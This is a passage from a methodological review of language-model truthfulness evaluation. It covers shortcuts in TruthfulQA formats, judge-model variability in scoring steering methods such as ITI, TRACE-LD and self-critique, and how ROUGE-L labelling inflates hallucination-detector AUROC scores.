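
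Scores on the new binary format and the older MC1 format aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on the binary version and around 20% on MC1, where the one correct answer is typically listed with four or five incorrect ones. Evans, Chua and Lin found that nearly all models scored higher on the binary version, and that scores on the two versions were closely related. If a paper reports 60% on "TruthfulQA multiple choice" without naming the version, the model could be slightly above chance or far above it.

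### Passing the test without the question

The binary version of TruthfulQA was a response to Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), which showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

The tree relies on two tricks. The first is to eliminate any answer that implies another listed answer, since it cannot be the only correct one. For example, when the choices for whether water can become wine include a plain "yes", a "yes" that credits Jesus and a "yes" that credits miracles, the tree eliminates the last two. The second trick is to choose the odd one out, because the incorrect answers are often paraphrases of one another. Turner worked through 256 questions to get the theoretical figure. A language model applying the tricks reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

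Both tricks require the model to see all the answers together. The original MC1 procedure scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare them, and this criticism largely doesn't apply to the MC1 scores for ITI, DoLa and their successors. Evans, Chua and Lin also argue that the old format would have been easier if models were exploiting the additional options, but they found it was harder. This is suggestive, but going from five or six options to two makes a test easier in itself, which could hide a modest effect of the tricks.

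The finding nevertheless changed practice. *Truth Neurons* (2025) adopted the binary version because of it.

The binary version has shortcuts of its own. Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer's wording: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied they are. The classifier had no access to the question or to the answer's meaning. It labelled 68.9% of answers in held-out pairs correctly, and 62.5% without the negation count. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

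Correct answers in TruthfulQA often contain negation partly because its questions are about misconceptions, and the correct response to a misconception is often to deny it. This is a problem for steering because ITI's probes are trained on the same kind of answers, so a direction that separates true from false answers may partly separate denials from assertions. Testing on held-out folds would not reveal this, since the test half has the same pattern as the training half, and a handful of training questions would be enough to learn it.

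If steering makes models deny more often, it should help on TruthfulQA but help little on trivia questions whose answers are names. The transfer results fit that prediction, but a general disturbance of the model would explain them equally well. Both improved answers that *TruthFlow* prints as examples are denials: Einstein did not fail any subjects at school, and nothing usually happens when someone rubs an old lamp.

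Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the surface differences, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding a set limit. The six-feature classifier has an AUROC of 0.528 on the remaining 476 pairs, down from 0.715 on all 790. Learning ITI's directions from these pairs and comparing them with the original directions would show how much of the effect depends on wording. The cleaning covers only the six features, so a fine-tuned model might still detect other surface differences.

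The same audit gave an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set. The hallucinated answers in that set average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a classifier could do very well by measuring length.

### Questions the unedited model already answers

In weight editing, a test question can be too easy for a different reason: the model may have known the answer before the edit. Suppose it already answers a share p of the questions correctly, and an editing method keeps those answers and repairs a share r of the rest. Its score after editing is

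score = p + (1 − p) · r

If the model already answers 40% of the test items correctly (p = 0.4), a method that does nothing scores 40%, one that repairs half of the errors scores 70%, and one that repairs 80% of them scores 88%. Including the items the model already answers correctly raises every score and narrows the gap between the two working methods from 30 points to 18.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) criticises existing editing datasets because they do not check that the model answers incorrectly before the edit. Its replacement, HalluEditBench, contains more than 6,000 verified hallucinations across nine domains and 26 topics. By design, the unedited model scores zero on the edited questions, so its score on them after editing is the share of hallucinations corrected.

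Methods with nearly perfect scores on the older datasets did much worse on the verified questions, and the ranking changed. GRACE and in-context editing (which supplies the new fact in the prompt) both leave the original weights unchanged, and they corrected the edited answers better than methods that alter the weights. Yang and colleagues also tested questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly, yet GRACE scored only 1.2% in their realistic evaluation. Verifying the questions clarifies the baseline but does not remove the effect of the answer format.

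Models hallucinate on different questions, so each model needs its own dataset of verified hallucinations. A higher repair rate on one model may only mean that its errors were easier to fix. Methods tested on the same model and dataset remain comparable.

TruthfulQA went through a looser version of this filter. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The filter was specific to GPT-3, a model from 2020, and newer models already answer many of the questions well. A steering method can only leave those answers unchanged or make them worse.

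## Judge models that score generated answers

Two teams can use the same questions, prompt and decoding settings and still report different scores if they judge differently which generated answers are truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues scored the answers by hand for their main results on TruthfulQA. Most later papers use a judge model, and the usual judge has changed several times since 2021.

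### The original judge and its replacements

Lin and colleagues also built the first judge, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on questions, answers and true-or-false labels. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's own reference answers, and about 15,500 were generated by the models in their study and labeled by humans. They trained a second model in the same way to judge informativeness. The training data for both models included every TruthfulQA question, because the models were meant only to judge new answers to those questions.

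The judge was tested by training it without one family of models and comparing its labels for that family with human labels. The reported agreement was 90–96%, but it dropped to 79.8% for GPT-3's answers to the long-form prompt. The judge tended to mark long, qualified answers as false and had a strong bias towards calling long answers informative.

These errors can change the size of a measured gain. Switching GPT-3 from the default prompt to the long-form prompt raised its truthful rate by 15.3 points by human labels and 19.9 points by GPT-judge's labels. For the helpful prompt, the gains were closer, at 37.7 points by human labels and 36.6 by GPT-judge's.

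Li and colleagues checked the judge on LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI, without knowing which answers were which. The judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they found no sign that it favoured either version. They attribute the lack of favouritism to ITI having little effect on the style of the answers, so the check doesn't apply to a method that makes answers much longer.

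GPT-judge is no longer available. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-3 models, including curie, the base model of GPT-judge. Users of likenneth's ITI repository instead train judges from davinci-002, the suggested replacement for curie, so their judges have the same training data as GPT-judge but a different base model.

Other teams switched to general-purpose models prompted with written instructions. *LoFiT* (2024) uses gpt-4-0314, with hand-labelled examples in the prompt to show what counts as informative. In *TruthFlow*, Wang and colleagues give GPT-4 the benchmark's correct and incorrect reference answers and ask it to judge, yes or no, whether the generated answer is truthful.

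These judges are being retired too. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an OpenAI email scheduling the shutdown of fine-tuned davinci-002 models for October 23, 2026. According to a list posted by a forum member in the same thread, OpenAI stopped accepting new training runs for davinci-002 in October 2024. The list is also the source for the dates given below for gpt-4-0314 and gpt-5-mini.

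| Judge | Where it appears | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 (curie) | Lin and colleagues, ITI, DoLa | ended January 4, 2024 |
| Fine-tuned davinci-002 | ITI repository, *Adaptive Activation Steering* | scheduled to end October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | *LoFiT* | ended March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-5-mini | *REAL* | scheduled to end December 11, 2026 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) | open-weight base model |

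A judge with open weights avoids this problem, because a team can store a copy and run it again years later. The Mistral-7B judges in the last row mark answers to a multilingual version of TruthfulQA. Trained annotators agreed with 91.8% of the judges' truthfulness labels and 97.5% of their informativeness labels. The annotators assessed the judges' labels instead of labelling the answers independently, which may have raised agreement. All the answers came from one model, so the test doesn't show whether the judges score answers from a method and its baseline by the same standard.

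### How a judge changes levels and gains

Let t be the share of answers that are really good, s the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad answers that it accepts by mistake. Then

score = f + (s − f) · t

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction s of good answers and a fraction f of bad ones. If a method raises t, the true share of good answers, by d, and s and f stay the same, the measured gain is (s − f) · d. For example, when t rises from 50% to 60%, the score from a lenient judge (s = 0.95, f = 0.20) rises from 57.5% to 65.0%, and the score from a strict judge (s = 0.70, f = 0.02) rises from 36.0% to 42.8%. The baselines differ by 21.5 points, but the gains of 7.5 and 6.8 points differ by only 0.7.

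The gains can diverge when the method changes a judge's error rates. Suppose a method makes answers longer but no better, so t stays at 50%. If the lenient judge now accepts 30% of bad answers instead of 20%, its score rises by 5 points. If the strict judge now accepts only 60% of good answers instead of 70%, its score falls by 5 points. A single accuracy figure for each judge would not reveal this, because it doesn't show whether the judge's error rates differ between the two sets of answers.

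Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, use a similar model for ratings from 1 to 5. For an answer of quality θ, judge j's rating depends on

α_j · (θ − β_j)

where β_j is the judge's severity and α_j is how strongly it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A difference in β mainly shifts all the scores, while a difference in α stretches or shrinks the gap between them.

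In one study, four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rated the same answers to questions from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges also rated answers already known to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, they gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. When the prompt included the correct answer, this rose to 97.5%, and the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

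Two papers that both name GPT-4 as their judge can therefore use different measures, if only one of them puts the reference answers in the prompt. Larger judges may need the reference less than these small ones did. Guerra and colleagues, who mainly studied systems in which several models discuss a question, found that showing the judge the discussion raised the rating of an identical answer for some judges and lowered it for others.

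### Sun's controlled study

Sun tested the judge alongside other conditions that can produce an apparent gain. The study covers 15 methods and five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, HaluEval's question-answering set and TriviaQA as benchmarks. Sun did not run every method on every model, and most of the detailed results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA.

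The six controls are:

1. Train learned methods on 512 HaluEval examples, so that they never see a TruthfulQA question.
2. Score the answers with more than one judge model and several judge prompts.
3. Compare each method with simple changes to the sampling settings.
4. Repeat the comparison on answers of limited length and on questions that the model didn't refuse.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the questions.
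6. Repeat the evaluation with three random seeds.

The three learned adapters, TRACE-LD, HiddenSteer and LoRA, are small trained add-ons to an unchanged model. TRACE-LD, which Sun studied most closely, takes the model's activations and highest token scores as input, then raises or lowers each token's score by up to 2. The deliberative methods make the model write more before giving its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons before it answers, and in self-critique, it criticises its first answer and then revises it.

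The main comparison uses 100 TruthfulQA questions and Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. "Both" is the percentage of answers marked truthful and informative.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 | |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | | | 61 | +2 |
| Nucleus sampling, 50% of probability | | | 61 | +2 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 | −1 |
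| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 | −2 |
| ITI, best setting | 68 | 65 | 56 | −2 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 | +1 |
| HiddenSteer | 58 | 60 | 53 | −6 |
| LoRA | 59 | 57 | 49 | −10 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 | +12 |

ITI's loss is relative to a greedy score of 58%. No earlier token-level method or learned adapter beat sampling at temperature 0.3, which needs no training and changes only one setting. Sampling at this temperature beat greedy decoding by only two questions here and by 1.0 point on all 817, both well within chance. TRACE-LD gained one question here but lost 2.0 points on the full benchmark, which is also within chance.

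The ITI and DoLa baselines are reimplementations, because the official DoLa code depends on an old software version that cannot run Llama-3. Sun tried seven layer settings for DoLa on 200 questions, and all scored below greedy decoding. Gema and colleagues also found no gain from DoLa on this model, so a coding mistake is unlikely to explain the result.

The contrastive decoding result is less certain. As the weight on the contrast rises from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of answers judged truthful rises from 84% to 93%, but the share judged informative falls from 76% to 42%, and the share judged both falls from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious without making it more accurate. The results at higher weights fit that conclusion, but the 66% at the lowest weight is seven points above greedy decoding in the main comparison. Either a weak contrast helped or the sweep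 over weights used a more lenient judge prompt. Including greedy decoding in the same sweep would show which.

TRACE-LD's behaviour suggests why it had so little effect. It changed 15.3% of the tokens, and about half of these were function words such as "the" and "of". Its built-in gate was meant to limit changes to risky places but stayed almost fully open. Sun trained 43 variants, and all scored within four points of one another, so poor settings probably don't explain the small effect.

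### Gains from reasoning before the answer

On 200 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score from 61.0% to 73.0%. A version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences scored 75.0%. Its answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for the greedy answers, so the gain doesn't come simply from longer answers.

Self-critique and rewriting the answer without any critique both scored 73.5% on 200 questions. Answering first and explaining afterwards scored 59.5%. Asking the model only to verify its answer scored 8.0%, because the model replied with little more than yes or no.

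Results on the other benchmarks depend on the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chain-of-thought prompting raised the TriviaQA score by 5.6 points, while TRACE-LD lowered it by 1.4. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain-of-thought prompting raised the TriviaQA score by 16.0 points but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, where the greedy baseline was already 76.1%, by 0.6.

The prompt's wording also affects the score. A prompt that asked the model to act as a fact-checker scored 93% on the first 100 questions and 80.2% on all 817, 19.1 points above greedy decoding. Sun leaves this prompt out of the main results because it tells the model to examine common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests. The generated answers are also missing, so no other judge can score them.

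The gain from self-critique shrinks from 12.5 points on 200 questions to 3.1 on the full benchmark of 817. Both figures correspond to a net improvement of 25 answers. If the 200 questions were part of the same run, self-critique would have had no net effect on the other 617. More likely, the two runs differed, for example in the prompt or the length limit.

The greedy baseline also varies within the study. On 100 questions it is 59% in the main comparison and 69% in the comparison of chain-of-thought prompts. On 200 questions it is 56.5%, 59.0% or 61.0%, depending on the table. The greedy answers average 554 characters in one comparison and 30.8 tokens in another. These must be different sets of answers, because 31 tokens of English rarely exceed 200 characters. The 12.0-point gain from chain-of-thought prompting is too large for this variation to explain, but the variation could easily obscure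 the one- and two-point differences among the token-level methods.

### The same answers under three judges

An extended version of the study rescores stored answers with other judges, so the answers cannot cause any change in the result. Sun gave each judge the same marking instructions and the 817 greedy answers and 817 TRACE-LD answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the original ones. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 perfect agreement.

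| Judge | Greedy | TRACE-LD | Gain | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B, run again | 63.2 | 64.1 | +1.0 | 94.5% | 0.88 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.6 | 49.1 | −1.5 | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 37.1 | −2.3 | 67.6% | 0.38 |

The greedy score is almost 22 points lower with GPT-6 Astra's marks than with the original Llama marks, but the adapter's loss changes by only 0.3 points, so the choice of judge here mostly affects the absolute scores. If a paper had copied the 61.1% baseline and scored its own method with GPT-6 Astra, a method that changed nothing would have appeared to lose almost 22 points.

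The gain changed most between the two sets of marks from Llama. The repeat run marked about 90 of the 1,634 answers differently, mostly more leniently, especially for the adapter. This may be because the original code used a fallback rule when the judge failed to return a usable score, while the new code tries again. All four gains are small enough to be due to chance, so the adapter had no detectable effect on these marks with any judge. With every judge, it also made answers less informative, by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

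For self-critique, the judges disagree about the direction of the effect.

| Judge | Gain from self-critique | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

None of the intervals includes zero. A paper that used only one of these judges could report a statistically significant gain or a statistically significant loss from the same answers. The intervals allow for the choice of questions but not for the choice of judge. (Qwen's gain starts from a new greedy score of 50.9%, because Sun had it mark both sets of answers afresh.)

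### Longer revisions

Sun wrote rules for grouping the 817 revisions by features of the text before splitting any scores. Compared with the first answer, 408 revisions were longer, 382 were shorter, and the rest were unchanged or had the same number of words. When GPT-6 Astra judged the answers, self-critique had no net effect on the score for the shorter revisions and lowered the score for the longer ones by 7.4 points. The longer revisions account for about 30 of the net loss of 32 answers.

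GPT-6 Astra also gave lower scores to the 236 revisions that contained leftover commentary, such as "Note:" or a reference to the revised answer. Their score fell by 8.1 points, compared with 2.1 points for the other changed revisions. The groups overlap, so it is unclear whether the length, the commentary or the content lowered the scores.

GPT-6 Astra's verdict could be right, since every extra sentence is another chance to assert something false, and a stronger judge may catch errors that the others miss. But it may also have penalised harmless commentary. The judges' informativeness scores differ too. Self-critique raised informativeness by 4.5 points when Qwen was the judge and by 0.2 with Llama, but lowered it by 1.0 with GPT-6 Astra. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge is right.

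Different length limits also complicate the comparison, because the first answer could use up to 128 tokens and the revision up to 256. By Sun's punctuation rule, 525 of the revisions completed an answer that had been cut off. Some of the gain in the Llama and Qwen scores may therefore come from the higher token limit. Greedy decoding with a limit of 256 tokens would be a better baseline because it would separate the effect of the critique from that of the extra tokens.

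### Differences between the two versions

The conference version, accepted at ICANN 2026, makes several stronger claims than the extended one. In its best-known contrast, TRACE-LD gains 7.5 points under "standard" conditions but loses 2.0 points under strict controls. It also reports that overlap between training and test questions can inflate gains sixfold.

The extended version keeps both results but notes that their protocols differ too much to attribute the difference to overlap alone. A separate experiment in the study supports this caution. With a simpler adapter and 200 questions, training on data that overlapped with 27% of the test lowered the score by 1.5 points, whereas the 7.5-point gain also came from training with about 27% overlap. If overlap inflates scores, it should have raised them in both experiments. The smaller differences are only a few questions each and may be due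 to chance.

| Matter | Conference version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test overlap | inflates gains sixfold | results kept, but overlap alone cannot explain them |
| Change of judge to Qwen | TRACE-LD loses 21 points on 100 questions | full answer records not recovered; loss of 1.5 points on 817 questions |
| TRACE-LD on questions not refused | −2.2 points | −2.7 points, with an interval from −11.9 to +7.0 |
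| Variation between seeds | a noise floor of 1.3 points | describes three particular runs |
| Prompting on HaluEval | gains of up to 30.5 points | unmatched gains omitted, because the prompted runs used fewer questions |

The most striking evidence that a judge can reverse a result was TRACE-LD's 21-point loss under Qwen on 100 questions. Qwen scored greedy decoding at 70% and TRACE-LD at 49%, while Llama with its default prompt gave TRACE-LD a one-point gain. The records are incomplete, so nobody can check that both judges scored the same answers. On the full benchmark, the loss under Qwen is only about 12 answers out of 817, so the 21-point figure is a poor guide to how much judges usually differ. The self-critique result is a smaller reversal, but it is much better evidence because the answers were stored.

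The judge's instructions had a large effect in the early runs as well. The same 100 greedy answers scored 83%, 80% and 76% under three sets of instructions. The default instructions had given 59% in the comparison with missing records, so the full range may be 24 points.

### Swapping judges across providers

Without human labels, a natural check is to repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. The self-critique result passes this check, with a gain of about three points under both the Llama and Qwen judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) examined how much evidence such agreement provides. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main results.

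Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends one request to two anonymous systems and votes for the better response. They took 4,000 of these votes, covering nine systems and 33 pairings. Five judge models then compared the same responses: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

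The judges agreed little with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim had expected this but predicted that the judges would still rank the nine systems much as the voters did. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They set a threshold of 0.8 for the median judge. The prediction failed, as the median was 0.67, with individual judges ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

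The human votes showed a clear winner for 23 of the 33 pairs. The next table shows how often each judge also reached a statistically clear conclusion on those pairs (coverage), and how often that conclusion matched the human one (precision). When two judges are combined, a conclusion counts only if both reached it.

| Source | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
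| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Sonnet | 19 of 23 | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Opus | 17 of 23 | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Majority of all five | 21 of 23 | 20 of 21 (95%) |

Requiring a second provider's judge to agree raised the average precision of the three low-cost judges from 80% to 90%. The whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and this filtering left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other did not improve precision, and both made the same single mistake. Without human labels, a team could not tell whether requiring agreement had removed mistakes or the judges had made the same ones.

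Collecting more verdicts from a poorly matched judge didn't help much. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts). Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference.

All three low-cost judges disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the responses where each had a preference. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened on 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but they would also all disagree with the vote whenever a voter made an unusual choice, because each comparison has only one vote.

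Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results for the Anthropic models. They disclose this and attribute it to logistics. The study's main finding about replication depends on one judge, Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. The votes measure which answers users prefer, not necessarily which are true, so the two larger Anthropic models' lower agreement with voters doesn't necessarily make them worse judges of facts than Haiku.

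Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than voters did. That bias should matter less when a judge compares a model with a steered version of itself, since both answers come from the same source. But the steered answers may differ in length, caution or format, so a preference for one style can still affect the gain. For self-critique, human labels for the 408 longer revisions and the corresponding first answers would address most of the disagreement, while another judge model would only add one more set of scores.

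## Correctness labels in hallucination detection

AUROC, which measures how well a hallucination detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, depends on the rule that labels each answer right or wrong. If the labelling rule has a bias, such as marking long answers wrong too often, any detector with the same bias will look better than it is.

### How word overlap marks an answer

Many detection papers label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall divides it by the number of words in the reference. The usual score combines the two:

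F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The answer counts as right if F1 reaches a threshold, such as 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the rule mislabelling answers. When the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813" and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the rule marks this correct answer wrong. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and the rule marks this incorrect answer right.

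If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words that contains it has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, a five-word answer passes and a six-word answer fails. Using recall alone would remove this penalty for length, but Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a model could then pass by listing several guesses.

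### Word overlap against human labels

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which is given the reference answer and labels each response correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals count as hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

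Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The paper reports precision, recall and agreement for each rule. If agreement means Cohen's kappa, only one set of counts fits all these figures.

| Labelling rule | Hallucinations caught, of 70 | Correct answers marked wrong, of 130 | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
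| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

ROUGE and the judge both caught almost every hallucination, but ROUGE marked 100 of the 130 correct answers as wrong. The judge was also somewhat stricter than the human labellers.

The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two rules disagree, so ROUGE probably agrees with people more often on ordinary answers than on this sample. An appendix describes the whole sample as disagreements, but this can't be right, because if each rule caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, they must have agreed on at least 64 of them.

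*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also describes ROUGE's errors inconsistently. In the August preprint, the abstract describes ROUGE as having high recall and very low precision, but the results section describes it as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The version published in November corrects one of the mistaken sentences, but a later paragraph still refers to ROUGE's "high precision", which contradicts the 0.401 in the table beside it.

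### How the detectors' scores change

The study tested six detectors, none of which needs labelled training data. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned, on average, to the tokens of its own answer. Length-normalised entropy applies a similar per-token average to ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary between samples, while LogDet and eRank measure the spread of activations within one answer.

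The table gives AUROC with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's labels, for prompts without example questions. The last row uses the number of tokens in the answer as its hallucination score.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.563 → 0.636 |
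| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.717 → 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.604 → 0.509 |
| Answer length | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.834 → 0.616 | 0.760 → 0.691 |

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank scores highest of the six detectors with ROUGE labels, and semantic entropy scores highest with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy's score changes less than most when the judge's labels replace ROUGE's, but it still falls by 0.107 on these answers. Across all three datasets, eight of the 36 detector scores are higher with the judge's labels, and seven of those eight are on Llama.

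The abstract reports a drop of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The score falls by 0.268, and the paper divides this by the lower score, 0.584. Readers would expect the fall to be measured against the starting score of 0.852, which gives 31.5%. The published version keeps the 45.9%, along with another table that divides by the ROUGE-based score, so eRank's average fall on Llama is 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Neither method of calculation accounts for the AUROC of 0.5 that random scoring gives. Perplexity's advantage over chance falls from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

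The AUROC of 0.852 is itself odd. Janiak and colleagues report that Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.423), and ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong. High perplexity should therefore go with answers that ROUGE marks correct, which would give an AUROC below 0.5. Yet none of the paper's AUROC values is below 0.5, even for detectors close to chance. The team may have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better, which the raw scores would confirm or rule out. If they did, the 0.852 belongs to a detector that flags the answers the model was most confident about.

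Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt makes the two sets of labels more alike. On Llama, perplexity then scores about 0.78 on average with either set. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, its score still falls from 0.804 with one set to 0.632 with the other. The examples also make Llama refuse 692 NQ-Open questions instead of 139, and these refusals make up about 27% of the answers that the judge's labels count as hallucinations. Some of what a detector finds in this setting may therefore be refusals, which are not false claims.

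### Why answer length does so well

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats all six detectors on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. ROUGE marks only 7.8% of those answers as correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge, so the ROUGE label depends heavily on whether the answer is short. This benefits detectors whose scores correlate with length. On Mistral, the correlation is 0.894 for Eigenscore, 0.803 for eRank and 0.631 for semantic entropy.

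Janiak and colleagues also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no facts. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

Length still has some predictive value when the judge supplies the labels. The next table shows AUROC averaged over the three datasets. It includes the length of the answer, the average length of the ten samples, and how much the sample lengths vary.

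| Detector, judge's labels | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Answer length | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Average sample length | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Variation in sample length | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.530 | 0.610 |

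Average length performs close to Eigenscore throughout and much better than perplexity on Mistral. The paper also claims that length can match or exceed semantic entropy, but with the judge's labels, the best length measure beats it in only one of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and ties with it in another.

A follow-up experiment suggests that answer length is an indirect sign of the model's uncertainty. When the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones (65.7 and 29.5). When it asked for a detailed answer, the averages were almost identical (197.1 and 196.9), so length could no longer separate them. The model seems to follow a request for brevity when it is certain of the answer and to elaborate when it isn't. Length is therefore informative only if the prompt allows it to vary with that uncertainty.

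Accuracy also fell from 69.7% with the briefest prompt to 60.4% with the detailed one. Janiak and colleagues conclude that length contributes to hallucination, which is plausible, but the question can affect both answer length and accuracy. Rewriting TriviaQA questions to make them ambiguous lengthened the answers and cut accuracy from 66.4% to 56.4%.

### Errors shared by the label and the detector

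Wrong labels do not necessarily favour any detector. Santilli and colleagues analyse the effect of labelling errors both when they are related to the detector's scores and when they are not.

Let A be the AUROC with true labels, a the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If, among answers that are truly right and among those that are truly wrong, the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

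measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (A − 0.5)

Every detector's measured AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. If the rule instead tends to mark correct answers as wrong when the detector's score is high, the measured AUROC is too high. The size of this error depends on the detector, so the ranking can change.

In the human study, the counts for ROUGE give a = 30/33 and b = 67/167, so the factor is 0.31. For the judge, a = 106/109 and b = 67/91, so the factor is 0.71. If labeling errors were unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.59 with ROUGE labels and 0.71 with the judge's. The sample's many disagreements distort these values, but ROUGE, as the less accurate rule, should still give the lower score. On Mistral, however, ROUGE gives the higher score in 17 of 18 comparisons,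 so its errors must be related to what the detectors measure. The increases on Llama under the judge are what one would expect from replacing noisy labels with better ones.

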